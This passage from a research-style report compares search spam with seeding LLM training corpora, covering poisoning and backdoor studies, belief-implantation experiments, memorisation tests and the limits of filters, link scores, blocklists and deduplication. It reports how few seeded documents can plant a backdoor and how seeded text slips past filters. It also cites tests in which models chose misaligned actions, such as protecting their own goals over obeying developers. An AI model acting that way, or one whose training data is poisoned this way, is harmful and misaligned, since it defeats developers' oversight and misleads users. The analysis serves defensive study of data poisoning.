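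More documents also bring diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. In both studies, the models trained on concentrated material after pretraining. A corpus seeder's documents are scattered among trillions of other tokens, so these counts are a better guide to how belief grows with repetition than to how many documents a seeder would need on the web.

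### Changing a model's disposition

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind the volunteer projects that publish fiction about well-behaved AI. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations made up about 1 percent of the tokens in both stages. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

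The researchers then presented each base model with scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as obeying its developers or protecting its own goals. For 2,671 of these scenarios, they had generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They used another 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect generalised.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
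|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The favourable text had a large effect, while the unfavourable text had a small one that did not extend to new scenarios. Text already in the pretraining data may explain some of this difference. The filter that removed writing about AI flagged 9.3 percent of that data, though it was broad and also caught some other material. The results suggest that the existing writing about AI already pushed the model towards bad behaviour. If so, adding more of the same kind would change little, whereas detailed accounts of AI systems making good decisions may have been scarce.

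Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the finished models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on favourable text chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. But when they added such text only near the end of training, the harm lasted. A seeder who tries to make future models worse could therefore have no effect, or even improve them, depending on the training stage at which a developer uses the text.

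Producing the favourable effect took about 7.5 million documents with 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as many tokens as the 250-document backdoor. Putting about 500 million tokens of favourable text in the final 1 percent of training was nearly as effective. The finished model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the researchers spread ten times as much text over the whole of training. Unlike a developer, a seeder cannot choose when the model processes the text.

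These results come from single training runs and from two-choice questions, which measure the answer a model selects rather than how it acts in practice. Many of the synthetic documents also described situations similar to those in the test questions. A seeder who doesn't know what situations a model will face could not match them so closely.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) changed a model's values with about half that share of added text. They inserted short reflections by an AI with the desired values into 51.4 million training documents, about a tenth of the total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the corpus. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on them from the beginning followed the desired principles more closely than one trained on them only in midtraining. For avoiding risky choices, the advantage of starting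 early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Adding the reflections late was enough to make the models resist attempts to bypass their safety training.

This result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues, who found that inserting text late captured most of the benefit, but the two teams used different kinds of text and different tests. The benefit of the inserted reflections also shrank when post-training did not match the character they described. Minder and colleagues could match the two stages because they controlled both, whereas an outsider can't choose the order of the corpus or the conversations a developer uses in post-training.

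Even so, a model already has dispositions when post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In Olmo 3, these patterns were present after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly the model expressed them without erasing them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a reason why some dispositions could persist. If two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in every training example, post-training cannot favour one over the other.

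None of this establishes how much text a volunteer project would need. The 400 million words of fiction in the Manifund proposal come to about 530 million tokens. That is close to the amount that worked at the end of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's training, but would be only 0.0036 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, about 1/280 of the share that Tice and colleagues used. They list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to shape a larger model's disposition.

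## Measuring whether a campaign has succeeded

Search spammers usually find out within days whether their pages rank well, but volunteers who publish stories about well-behaved AI may never learn whether the stories changed a model. A search company can look for spam in the results people see, whereas an AI developer has to worry about a few documents that could be anywhere in a corpus.

### Quick feedback for spammers

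A spammer can enter a query and see where a page ranks. The site's visitor logs show how many people visited and often which page they came from, and its order numbers show how many tried to buy something. Wang and colleagues could follow this traffic themselves because 647 counterfeit stores had left their visitor statistics public.

Spammers learn of failures just as quickly. In February 2014, a brand owner seized the web address of a store selling fake Abercrombie clothes, and new orders there slowed immediately. Spammers often reacted to a seizure within days by sending visitors to another address, and a new address could rank well within 24 hours. The operators of the counterfeit Chanel store had already moved to a second address when they lost the first on 11 July 2014.

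Spammers can also see how Google's countermeasures affect them. Google began releasing an update to its spam detection on 18 August 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update*). By 24 August, a search consultant was reporting a big drop for a site with 1.3 million pages (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Confirms Its Search Spam Team Is Fighting Spam*). SE Ranking, a company that tracks search results, found an 82 percent increase in pages dropping out of the top 100.

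Rank has become harder to measure automatically, though spammers can still count their visits and orders. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking ranks. Ahrefs, which sells such software, estimates that this affects 5 to 20 percent of the pages collected, depending on the provider.

People who want chatbot citations also get daily feedback, but it is less reliable. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) put questions about four Swiss markets to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over about 45 days. It also repeated prompts on a single day, because a chatbot's answers can vary even when nothing on the web has changed. Researchers also don't always agree on what to count. In *User First Intelligence*, two definitions of a citation in Google's AI Overviews gave totals that differed by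 a factor of up to 2.94.

### What a corpus seeder can find out

Corpus seeders get their first feedback from Common Crawl, whose public index lists the pages in each monthly crawl, though they have to download a page to check that it contains the planted text. Zhang and colleagues note that commercial crawlers, including those of AI companies, do not publish what they fetch or store. A seeder can search a finished corpus only if its developer has released it. Even then, Poison Fountain's output is hard to find because the service writes new text for every request, leaving no fixed passage to search for.

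Even after a document is included in a training corpus, the seeder cannot tell whether it had any effect until a developer has trained and released a model, which often takes a year or more. A backdoor is then fairly easy to check, because the seeder knows the trigger and few other explanations would fit the response, but a shift in the opinions the model expresses is much harder to detect.

In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, fine-tuning cut the shift in company preference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent questions, n, that a tester would have to ask both a seeded and a clean model to detect a shift of size Δ:

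n ≈ 3.92 / Δ²

Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 110 questions per model, and detecting the 2.6-point shift would take about 5,800. Both estimates are for preferences near 50 percent and a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift.

Graf and colleagues could make this comparison because they had also trained clean models, but a seeder has no clean version of a commercial chatbot. The previous release is a poor substitute because the developer will have changed much else since, and other people will have kept writing about the same companies.

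### Why some seeders accept the wait

Slow feedback makes trial and error inefficient. A spammer who can test a change in a week gets about 52 attempts a year, while a seeder who waits a year for each model gets one. By then the developer may also have changed the filters. Poison Fountain announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Its organisers can hardly have used released models to choose between them, because probably no model trained on the first version had been released by June.

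A seeder with enough money could get faster answers by running public filters or training a small model. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four servers. But such a test may be a poor guide to a much larger model with different filters and post-training.

Seeders also have few successes to copy. A spammer can study whichever page ranks first, but nobody can see which planted documents changed a commercial model. Seeders may therefore keep using ineffective methods for years, so a long-running campaign is not necessarily working.

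Most search spammers could not wait that long, because they need sales to pay for the next round of pages. A state can fund a campaign for years without any sales, and its contractors can report how much they produced instead of whether it affected a model.

Ideological seeders may settle for a chance of success, or have another goal that they can measure sooner. Tarpits, for example, waste a crawler's time whether or not their text enters a corpus. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own crawler, it finished an ordinary site after 395 requests, but in a tarpit called Iocaine it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when they stopped it at 1,500. A website owner can see this kind of result immediately in the server logs. In the Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, people disagreed most about whether the tools' output gets through developers' filters, yet some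 used the tools anyway.

### DFRLab's completion tests

Researchers can look for traces of a campaign by testing whether a model has memorised the campaign's text. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base on text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, and found no sign of memorisation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab chose a base model because post-training can hide what a chatbot has memorised. The same method gave very different results with other texts.

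One of these texts was a January 2023 RT article that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost verbatim, as well as companies' phone numbers from other press releases.

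*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens after inserting passages at random between 0 and 256 times. How well a model memorised a passage depended on how often the passage occurred relative to the size of the corpus. The models could also forget passages that did not recur later in training. A model may therefore memorise less verbatim text from a site with 10,000 different articles than from one article that occurs many times.

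DFRLab's comparison cannot confirm this explanation. Meta removes duplicates, so the 17 archived copies were not necessarily all in the training data, and other websites may have reprinted the article. DFRLab does not report how many Reliable Russian News articles it tried. Wei and colleagues also point out that a model may memorise a sentence because it is simple rather than frequent, so they assigned the number of repetitions at random.

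If a model can recite an article verbatim, that is strong evidence that it trained on the article or a copy of it, but not that it treats the article's claims as true. A base model can continue a famous novel without treating it as fact, and a model that can recite the RT article may also have learned the rebuttals. Many differently worded articles could change a model's answers even if it can't recite a passage from any of them. A test for memorised text could also miss a backdoor, because a larger corpus weakens verbatim memory but hardly changes how many documents a simple backdoor needs.

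*Believe It or Not* describes three better signs of belief. A model that believes a planted claim should use it in tasks that involve it only indirectly, defend it when challenged, and represent it internally in much the same way as true statements. For example, to test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked a model to write software for a smart oven. They also had a second model argue against the planted claims over four turns of conversation. A model can show some of these signs without the others. One trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

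DFRLab argues that the laboratory story could have an outsized effect on a model's view of the world because non-Russian outlets have written little about it. That is plausible, but the completion test did not measure it. The researchers could have tested this by asking the model about biological research in Ukraine without quoting the article, then challenging its answers.

The tests also provide almost no evidence about the Pravda network, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab used the model because few large base models are public, and in April 2026 described it as roughly two generations behind the frontier. By then, more than three years had passed since RT published its article, so even a successful test provided feedback very slowly.

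### Clean results and a clean corpus

Google judges its defences mainly by what users see. Its *This year in Search Spam* (2019) put spam at well under 1 percent of the results people visited. Google (2021) estimated that in 2020 its automated systems kept more than 99 percent of visits from Search free of spam, even though it was discovering 40 billion spammy pages a day. Both 2020 figures can be true because most spam pages get few visits. Google keeps some of them out of its index and checks the rest again when they match a query.

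Google (2023) again reported that more than 99 percent of visits were free of spam, this time for 2022. This appears to be the latest such figure it has published. It also said that SpamBrain, its main detection system, found five times as many spam sites as in 2021. A large change in the amount of spam Google detects may therefore barely affect the share of clean visits.

More recent figures measure other things. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reported 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content in results. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* still cites 40 billion pages a day, and a Google employee repeated that number at an event in 2026. Schwartz points out in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (2026) that the number is old. Google said at the same event that the amount of new content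 had grown greatly, so 40 billion is unlikely to be a current measurement.

The 99 percent figure is Google's own estimate, and spam that Google fails to recognise may count as clean. An average over all visits can also hide serious problems with particular searches. In the counterfeit study, spam filled up to 40 percent of the top ten results for Moncler, but those searches are a tiny part of Google's traffic.

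AI developers cannot use a similar measure, because a model can learn from a document that no person ever visits. A corpus could be 99.99999 percent clean and still contain 250 seeded documents, the number that produced a backdoor in experiments. Developers therefore need to know how many seeded documents are left in the corpus, as well as their share of it.

### What a 99 percent filter leaves behind

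Suppose a corpus has 3 billion good pages, close to the number of web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, and 250 seeded pages. A filter catches 99 percent of the seeded pages and wrongly removes 0.1 percent of the good ones:

Seeded pages left: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

Good pages lost: 3,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000,000

The backdoor failed with 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so two or three seeded pages would almost certainly be too few. Losing one good page in a thousand is also acceptable, unless the losses fall mainly on one subject or a language with little text online. But the filter removes about 12,000 good pages for every seeded one, so reviewing its decisions by hand would not be practical.

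If the seeder gets 25,000 pages to the filter, a hundred times as many as before, 250 get through, which is again enough for the backdoor. The developer still loses 3 million good pages but gets less protection. The next table shows how accurate the filter would have to be to let through no more than 100 seeded pages.

| Seeded pages reaching the filter | Pages left by a 99% filter | Catch rate needed to leave 100 |
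|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 99.96% |

If seeders publish ten times as many pages, the developer must cut the share it misses to a tenth to keep the number that get through from rising. A stricter filter will usually remove more good pages too. If it removed 1 percent of the good pages, the developer would lose 30 million.

The filter still makes the seeder's task much harder. If the developer adds it at the end of the ordinary pipeline, getting 250 comments into the corpus takes about 19 million attempts instead of the 190,000 estimated earlier. That many similar comments might also attract attention and be easier to detect. The Pravda network's 15 million articles, many of them copies, suggest that a state-backed campaign can produce text on nearly that scale.

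These calculations assume the filter misses pages at random. Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of page, and a seeder who happened to use one of them could get nearly everything through. A filter as accurate as the one in the example may not exist. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning attacks through existing filters, and the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. They also asked six language models to identify errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

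Developers also have trouble measuring how many seeded pages a filter misses. If 1 percent of search visits led to spam, a random sample of 10,000 visits would contain about 100 examples. But if 250 pages out of 3 billion were seeded, a developer would have to inspect about 36 million random pages to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A more practical test is to add known seeded pages to a private copy of the pipeline and count how many survive, much as Graf and colleagues did with planted comments. This test measures the catch rate only for the kinds of seeded page the developer has thought to include.

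## Search defences that work by lowering a page's position

Search companies often fight spam by moving a page down the results or putting a warning beside it, so that fewer people visit. A corpus seeder doesn't need visitors, so these defences protect training data only if they also change which pages a crawler fetches or which documents a developer keeps. Demotion and warning labels do neither by themselves. Link analysis has some effect, because crawlers use it to decide how much of each site to fetch.

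### Demotion and warning labels

A search engine that detects a spam campaign can demote the campaign's pages or drop them from its index. Either action can ruin a business that depends on search visitors. After the KEY campaign's search results collapsed, Wang and colleagues tried to buy from its stores and found that they had stopped processing orders. Google may not have caused the collapse, however.

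Both measures leave the page on the web. Common Crawl runs its own crawler and sets its own priorities, so it can collect a page that Google has demoted to position 500. Google could exclude demoted pages from its own models' training data, but other developers do not have its list of them.

Demotion should still work against campaigns that want chatbot citations, because chatbots fetch pages that rank well. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, reports preliminary figures from a marketing firm. A site in first place on Google had a 46 to 48 percent chance of being cited by an AI system, compared with about 37 percent for second place and 19 to 20 percent for tenth. Rank may not explain the whole difference, because better pages may both rank higher and attract more citations.

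Warning labels performed poorly even against search spam. Since 2010, Google has marked some results with the words "This site may be hacked". Wang and colleagues found this label on 68,193 poisoned results, or 2.5 percent of the total. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, while the results that led shoppers to counterfeit stores were often other pages on the site. If Google had labelled every poisoned result from the same sites, it would have labelled 102,104, still less than 4 percent. Users could also click straight to a labelled page, whereas Google's malware warning showed them a full-page notice first.

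The labels also came late. Google took an average of between 13 and 32 days to label the 694 doorway sites that the researchers had seen unlabelled. The estimate is a range because a site could disappear from the results before reappearing with a label. The average campaign got most of its results within 51 days, so this delay could cover a quarter to more than half of that time.

Faster and wider labelling would not keep a page out of a corpus, because the label appears on Google's results page and a crawler stores the page itself. The list of detected sites could be more useful, if a developer can get it. A month's delay matters much less to a developer, who takes many months to build a corpus and train a model. But a list that covered 2.5 percent of the spam would miss nearly all of it. Discarding whole sites would also remove legitimate pages, because most of the doorways were on hacked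 sites.

Click records help little because a page that nobody visits produces none. Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) also note in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* that only commercial search engines can collect enough clicks. Human raters cannot check enough sites. A widely used set of hand-labelled examples contains 222 hosts labelled as spam, while one academic crawl discovered 641 million hosts.

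### PageRank, TrustRank and harmonic centrality

Link scores are a more promising defence for a corpus because they exist before anyone enters a query. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares PageRank to a surfer who usually follows a random link but sometimes jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. The jumps are as likely to land on a spam page as on an honest one, so a spam farm gains score with every page its owner adds.

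Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed where the surfer jumps. In TrustRank, a human expert checks a small set of pages, and the surfer jumps only to those the expert judged good. Trust then spreads through their links. Ignoring jumps, a trusted page with a score of 1 and two links passes 1/2 to each page it links to. If one of those pages also has a link from another trusted page with a score of 1 and three links, it gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Because the surfer sometimes jumps instead of following a link, the trust passed on shrinks at each further step.

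TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, though there are exceptions, such as message boards where spammers post links. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested it on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine and reported that fewer than 200 trusted sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

A high TrustRank score is evidence that a page is good, but a low score is little evidence that it is bad, because an honest page that nobody has linked to scores as low as spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues accept this limit and describe a useful trust score as one that identifies some good pages and leaves the rest undecided. A search engine can rank the undecided pages below the trusted ones and still give users good answers, but a developer who discarded them from a corpus would lose a lot of honest text.

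Common Crawl ranks sites mainly by harmonic centrality, which depends on distance:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u)

Here d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest route between site v and another site u. If ten sites are one link away, 100 are two links away and 3,000 are three links away, the score is 10/1 + 100/2 + 3,000/3 = 1,060. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank. A farm of 1,000 sites that link directly to a target adds at most 1,000 to its score, which is far less than the scores of well-connected sites.

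A single link from a popular site can add far more. Using a 2007 crawl of 6.3 billion pages, Cui and colleagues counted the domains at each distance from google.com and from hotsiteskey.info, a much less reputable domain that had obtained a link from adobe.com.

| Links away | Domains leading to google.com | Domains leading to hotsiteskey.info |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 million | 2,320 |
| 2 | 15.5 million | 1.7 million |
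| 3 | 6.2 million | 15.6 million |
| 4 | 731,000 | 6.6 million |
| 5 | 62,800 | 752,000 |

Cui and colleagues do not calculate harmonic centrality, but their counts imply scores of about 12.2 million for google.com and 7.9 million for hotsiteskey.info. The obscure domain has about a thousandth as many direct links as Google but nearly two thirds of its score. It could still rank below millions of other domains, because a gap in score this small can correspond to a large gap in rank. How much the link from adobe.com would help it therefore depends on whether a crawler uses scores or ranks.

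The best method in the comparison counted only the domains exactly two links away. In the 2007 crawl, it put one spam domain in the top 1,000, while PageRank put more than 30. TrustRank did better than PageRank in most tests but never beat the two-link count. Longer lists of trusted sites generally made TrustRank worse, partly because reputable sites also link to dubious ones.

### How a crawl budget limits link spam

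A crawler cannot download every address it discovers, so it needs a budget that limits how many pages it fetches from each site. In the design that Cui and colleagues describe, top-ranked domains get large budgets that shrink with rank. All other domains get the same small default, which might be ten pages a day. The researchers estimate that the top 1,000 domains supplied about 18 percent of Google's index in 2008, on average about 30,000 times as many pages per domain as the rest.

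Without budgets, spam can overwhelm a crawler. If a page links to 1,000 invented host names, and each host serves a page linking to 1,000 more, the crawler has a billion addresses to visit after three rounds. Early versions of Cui and colleagues' crawler regularly got stuck this way. A budget prevents this even when nobody has identified the spam. The researchers see no need for the crawler to distinguish spam from obscure honest sites, because it can fetch both slowly and leave classifiers to sort them later.

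A crawler can discover far more spam than it fetches, as Common Crawl's 2017 figures show. Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, estimated that link-spam clusters might account for half or more of the 5.1 billion hosts in Common Crawl's link graph. The graph includes every host that a crawled page links to, even if the crawler has never visited it. Nagel and his colleagues identified 300,000 spam domains, whose share depends heavily on what one counts.

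| What is counted | Total | From the identified spam domains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts in the link graph | 5.1 billion | 2.25 billion | 44% |
| Domains in the link graph | 93 million | 300,000 | 0.3% |
| Domains in the October crawl | 26 million | 70,000 | 0.3% |
| Pages in the October crawl | 3.6 billion | 56 million | 1.6% |

On average, each spam domain had 7,500 host names. The owner of a domain can create any number of host names under it, but usually has to pay to register another domain. A crawler with a limit for each domain visits some of these hosts, and the rest appear in the graph only as names. In October 2017, Common Crawl had one page for every 40 hosts on the spam domains.

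But the same figures suggest that the crawler did not recognise these domains as spam. It fetched pages from about 23 percent of them, not much below the 28 percent for all domains in the graph. It fetched an average of 800 pages from each spam domain it visited, compared with 138 for crawled domains in general. The budget appears to have limited the spam's growth while still allowing some domains many pages. Nagel announced that Common Crawl would start penalising the identified domains.

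For a search engine, 1.6 percent of pages is a small problem that ranking can reduce further. In a training corpus, the number of pages matters as well as their share, and 56 million is more than 200,000 times the 250 documents that produced a simple backdoor in experiments. Link spam differs from corpus seeding, and a curation pipeline would remove much of it, but a crawl budget that keeps the share of unwanted pages low can still let in a very large number. At ten pages a day, a crawler would collect 250 pages from one obscure site in 25 days. A budget is a greater obstacle to a campaign that relies on volume, such as the Pravda network, since Common Crawl has archived only a small part of the network's English-language articles.

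Burns, who works at Common Crawl, confirms that its crawler uses harmonic centrality to set priorities and visits higher-scoring sites more often. He argues that this gives those sites a larger presence in training data. Search marketers have taken an interest, and one consultant has built a free tool that shows the scores of about 18 million domains.

More frequent visits may add less than Burns suggests. A crawler that returns to an unchanged page only collects another copy, which pipelines like Olmo 3's delete. Repeat visits matter more for collections like FineWeb, which can keep a copy from each monthly crawl. Links have a more direct effect when they lead the crawler to fetch pages it would otherwise have skipped.

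### Whether well-linked sites supply better training text

Recent experiments give little support for excluding poorly linked sites, though developers would have a good reason to do so if those sites made models worse.

*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated several crawlers on a collection of 900 million English web pages. Each crawler fetched 20 million pages, on which the researchers trained a 411-million-parameter model. One crawler favoured pages with many incoming links, a measure that closely tracks PageRank. Another chose pages at random, and the researchers' own crawler, Craw4LLM, favoured pages that a quality classifier rated highly.

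They compared these models with a reference model trained on a sample of the top-rated tenth of the whole collection. On 23 tests, the model from the link-based crawl reached 69.5 percent of the reference model's score, the one from the random crawl 78.1 percent, and the one from Craw4LLM 95.3 percent. The researchers estimate that the link-based crawler would have to fetch nearly five times as many pages to match Craw4LLM. The same classifier guided Craw4LLM's crawl and selected the reference text, which favours Craw4LLM somewhat but does not explain why following links did worse than choosing at random.

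In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, tested Common Crawl's own use of links. He scored about 3 million documents, sampled from 532,628 hosts in an early 2024 crawl, with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Six measured general quality and four detected particular topics. He then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10 percent of the pages and had to decide which hosts to visit first.

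Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order, depending on the classifier. With DCLM's classifier, it did worse than random. An ideal policy, given each host's share of good pages in advance, yielded 4 to 8 times as many as random order. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, in the simulated crawl from 422 to 223.

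Language explains part of this. The DCLM classifier, trained on English, gives non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones. Its scores fall slightly as centrality rises across all hosts, but rise slightly among English hosts alone. But language cannot explain Yu and colleagues' result, because their simulated crawls contained only English pages.

Ostendorff also examined what Common Crawl had fetched from 5.65 million hosts. The share of a host's known pages that had been fetched was barely correlated (−0.08) with the share of its fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The median share passing the filter was 20 percent among the least-crawled hosts and 4 percent among those crawled almost completely. He estimates that this one crawl missed 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses were already known, many of them on news sites and scholarly archives. He doesn't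 consider this a defect, since Common Crawl is meant to be a broad sample of the web, not a source designed for language models.

The crawler had already fetched nearly all the known pages of most of these hosts, so better links would make little difference to a small site already in the archive. Links matter more when a site is new to the crawler or has far more pages than the crawler will fetch.

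Ostendorff proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each host, score them, and crawl deeper where the sample scores well. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every host to the same depth, while using centrality to set the depth made almost no difference. The method works because about half the variation in quality scores is between hosts, so a few pages give a fair idea of a host's other pages. If Common Crawl adopted it, a site with few links but well-written pages could get a deep crawl, which would help honest small publishers but could also help a seeder whose documents score well.

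Badoni and colleagues tested the use of links at a later stage, when a developer chooses among pages already collected. Their method, WebGraphMix, relies mainly on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest paths between other hosts. They trained models on text from the most central hosts, the least central hosts and mixtures of the two, then averaged accuracy over 23 tests.

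| Training text | 412-million-parameter model | 1.4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample of all hosts | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Most central hosts only | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Least central hosts only | 31.6% | 40.0% |
| Half from each group | 31.5% | 41.4% |

The larger model did best with an even mixture, scoring 1.6 points above uniform sampling. Choosing hosts by a stand-in for PageRank gave a score of 39.6 percent, slightly below uniform sampling. Ostendorff notes that DCLM's developers had earlier divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group beat a random sample.

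The evidence for the even mixture is weaker than the 1.6-point gain suggests, since the same mixture lowered the smaller model's score by a point. Badoni and colleagues think larger models can make better use of the variety, but they tried six mixtures at each size, and the best of six will tend to look good partly by luck. Three of the 23 tests account for more than half of the larger model's gain. On one of them, a set of common-sense questions, scores ranged from 20.1 to 34.2 percent across the six mixtures.

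The evidence against preferring well-linked sites is more consistent. Text from central hosts alone did slightly worse than a uniform sample at both model sizes, and also did worse under a second measure of centrality. Different kinds of site may help with different skills. Peripheral hosts improved the larger model's factual knowledge by about a point, and central hosts improved its symbolic reasoning by a similar amount. The peripheral sites included those of a dance-film company and a personal writing blog, which few people link to but contain ordinary human prose.

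A developer who cares only about performance therefore has little reason to exclude obscure sites, and may even want more of them. If the least central quarter of the text supplied half of the training data, a document in that quarter, whether seeded or not, would be twice as likely to be included as under uniform sampling.

These results also suggest that excluding obscure sites for security might not reduce a model's performance much. The larger model lost only 0.4 points when trained on central hosts alone, which a developer worried about seeding might accept. The loss could be greater for a very large model, which needs far more text than the 28 billion tokens in this experiment. It could also be uneven, since favouring central hosts reduced the variety of top-level domains in Ostendorff's simulation.

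Nobody knows how much protection the developer would get in return. Yu and colleagues, Ostendorff, and Badoni and colleagues measured how useful text is for training but did not test whether their methods admit or reject seeded documents. A fluent false article could score well with a quality classifier and improve a model's general ability while teaching it something untrue. Seeded documents may be more common on obscure sites, where a campaign can publish whatever it likes, but these studies did not measure that either.

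A link threshold would also miss text that outsiders add to well-known sites. In WebGraphMix, every document inherits the score of its host, so a planted comment gets the same score as the article above it. The most central hosts that Badoni and colleagues list include Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and the English Wikipedia, which all publish text from the public.

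## Defences that work by keeping pages out

An AI developer cannot demote a document that a model has already learned from, so a defence against corpus seeding has to act before training, when software selects the text. Developers already use several such defences, though mostly to remove junk.

### Removal from the index and domain blocklists

Removing a spam site from a search index does not affect a corpus that starts from Common Crawl, but it can matter when the company that runs the search engine also trains models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian search company Yandex, describes web data that the developers selected from Yandex's own search index and from pages that Yandex Search had returned for users' queries. If Yandex removes a page from the index before the developers select their data, the page cannot enter the corpus this way. A page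 that ranks well can also enter through the search results, so a seeder who targets such a developer has some of a spammer's reasons to care about rank.

A domain blocklist works without a search engine. The developer lists offending domains and discards every page from them, whatever the page contains. This takes very little computing time. The developer can also apply today's list to pages that Common Crawl fetched years ago, provided training has not begun.

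A blocklist is hard to maintain when a network keeps adding domains. Listing a registered domain covers all its subdomains, but the operators can register another domain at any time, and its pages stay eligible until someone connects it to the network. Google treats creating new sites or subdomains to continue a violation as circumvention, and can take broader action in response. To apply a similar rule, a developer would have to know who runs each site. Outside researchers do some of this work. CheckFirst maintains a dashboard of the Pravda network's output, which DFRLab used to look for the network's articles in Common Crawl.

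Republishing is harder to defend against, because a developer who blocks all of the Pravda network's domains can still collect the stories it copies from their original publishers or from others who reprint them. Blocking Russian state media too would leave the model with less information about what the Russian government says, which users may have good reasons to ask about. Shared text is also not suspicious in itself. Google's rules on third-party content, for example, allow news sites to carry syndicated articles from other publications.

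Blocking whole domains also removes legitimate text. A list that matched the word "Pravda" in domain names would exclude established Slovak and Ukrainian newspapers. Domains can change hands too, and Google's examples of abuse include casino content on a former elementary school's site. In a corpus that goes back to 2013, blocking that domain would remove the school's old pages along with the casino's, unless the blocklist entry had a start date.

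Existing filters do not even remove all ordinary web spam. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports varying amounts of "polluted vocabulary", such as terms from adult sites, in mainstream open Chinese corpora, many of which derive from Common Crawl. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the paper's pollution ratio for adult content was 28 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026.

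### Duplicate removal

Duplicate removal limits what a seeder can gain by repeating a document. If a campaign posts one article on 1,000 sites, a pipeline that removes duplicates across the whole collection keeps only one copy. Deleting exact copies cut *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, from 786 million extracted documents to 111 million, a drop of 86 percent.

The limit on how many copies survive depends on how widely the software looks for them. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each monthly crawl, so a page that stayed online for a year could enter the dataset about twelve times. Olmo 3's developers deleted exact copies across the whole collection, but divided it into 32 parts before looking for near-copies. If near-copies of an article fell into different parts, up to 32 could survive, which is still a severe limit on a network that copies its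 own articles thousands of times.

Graf and colleagues nevertheless found that a duplicate filter made no difference to how many planted comments survived. The filter compared whole documents, and the comments were on many different host pages. A common measure of similarity divides what two documents share by everything that appears in either of them. Suppose two pages have 600 different words each, none of them in common, and both carry the same 40-word comment. Their similarity is

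40 / (600 + 600 + 40) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent

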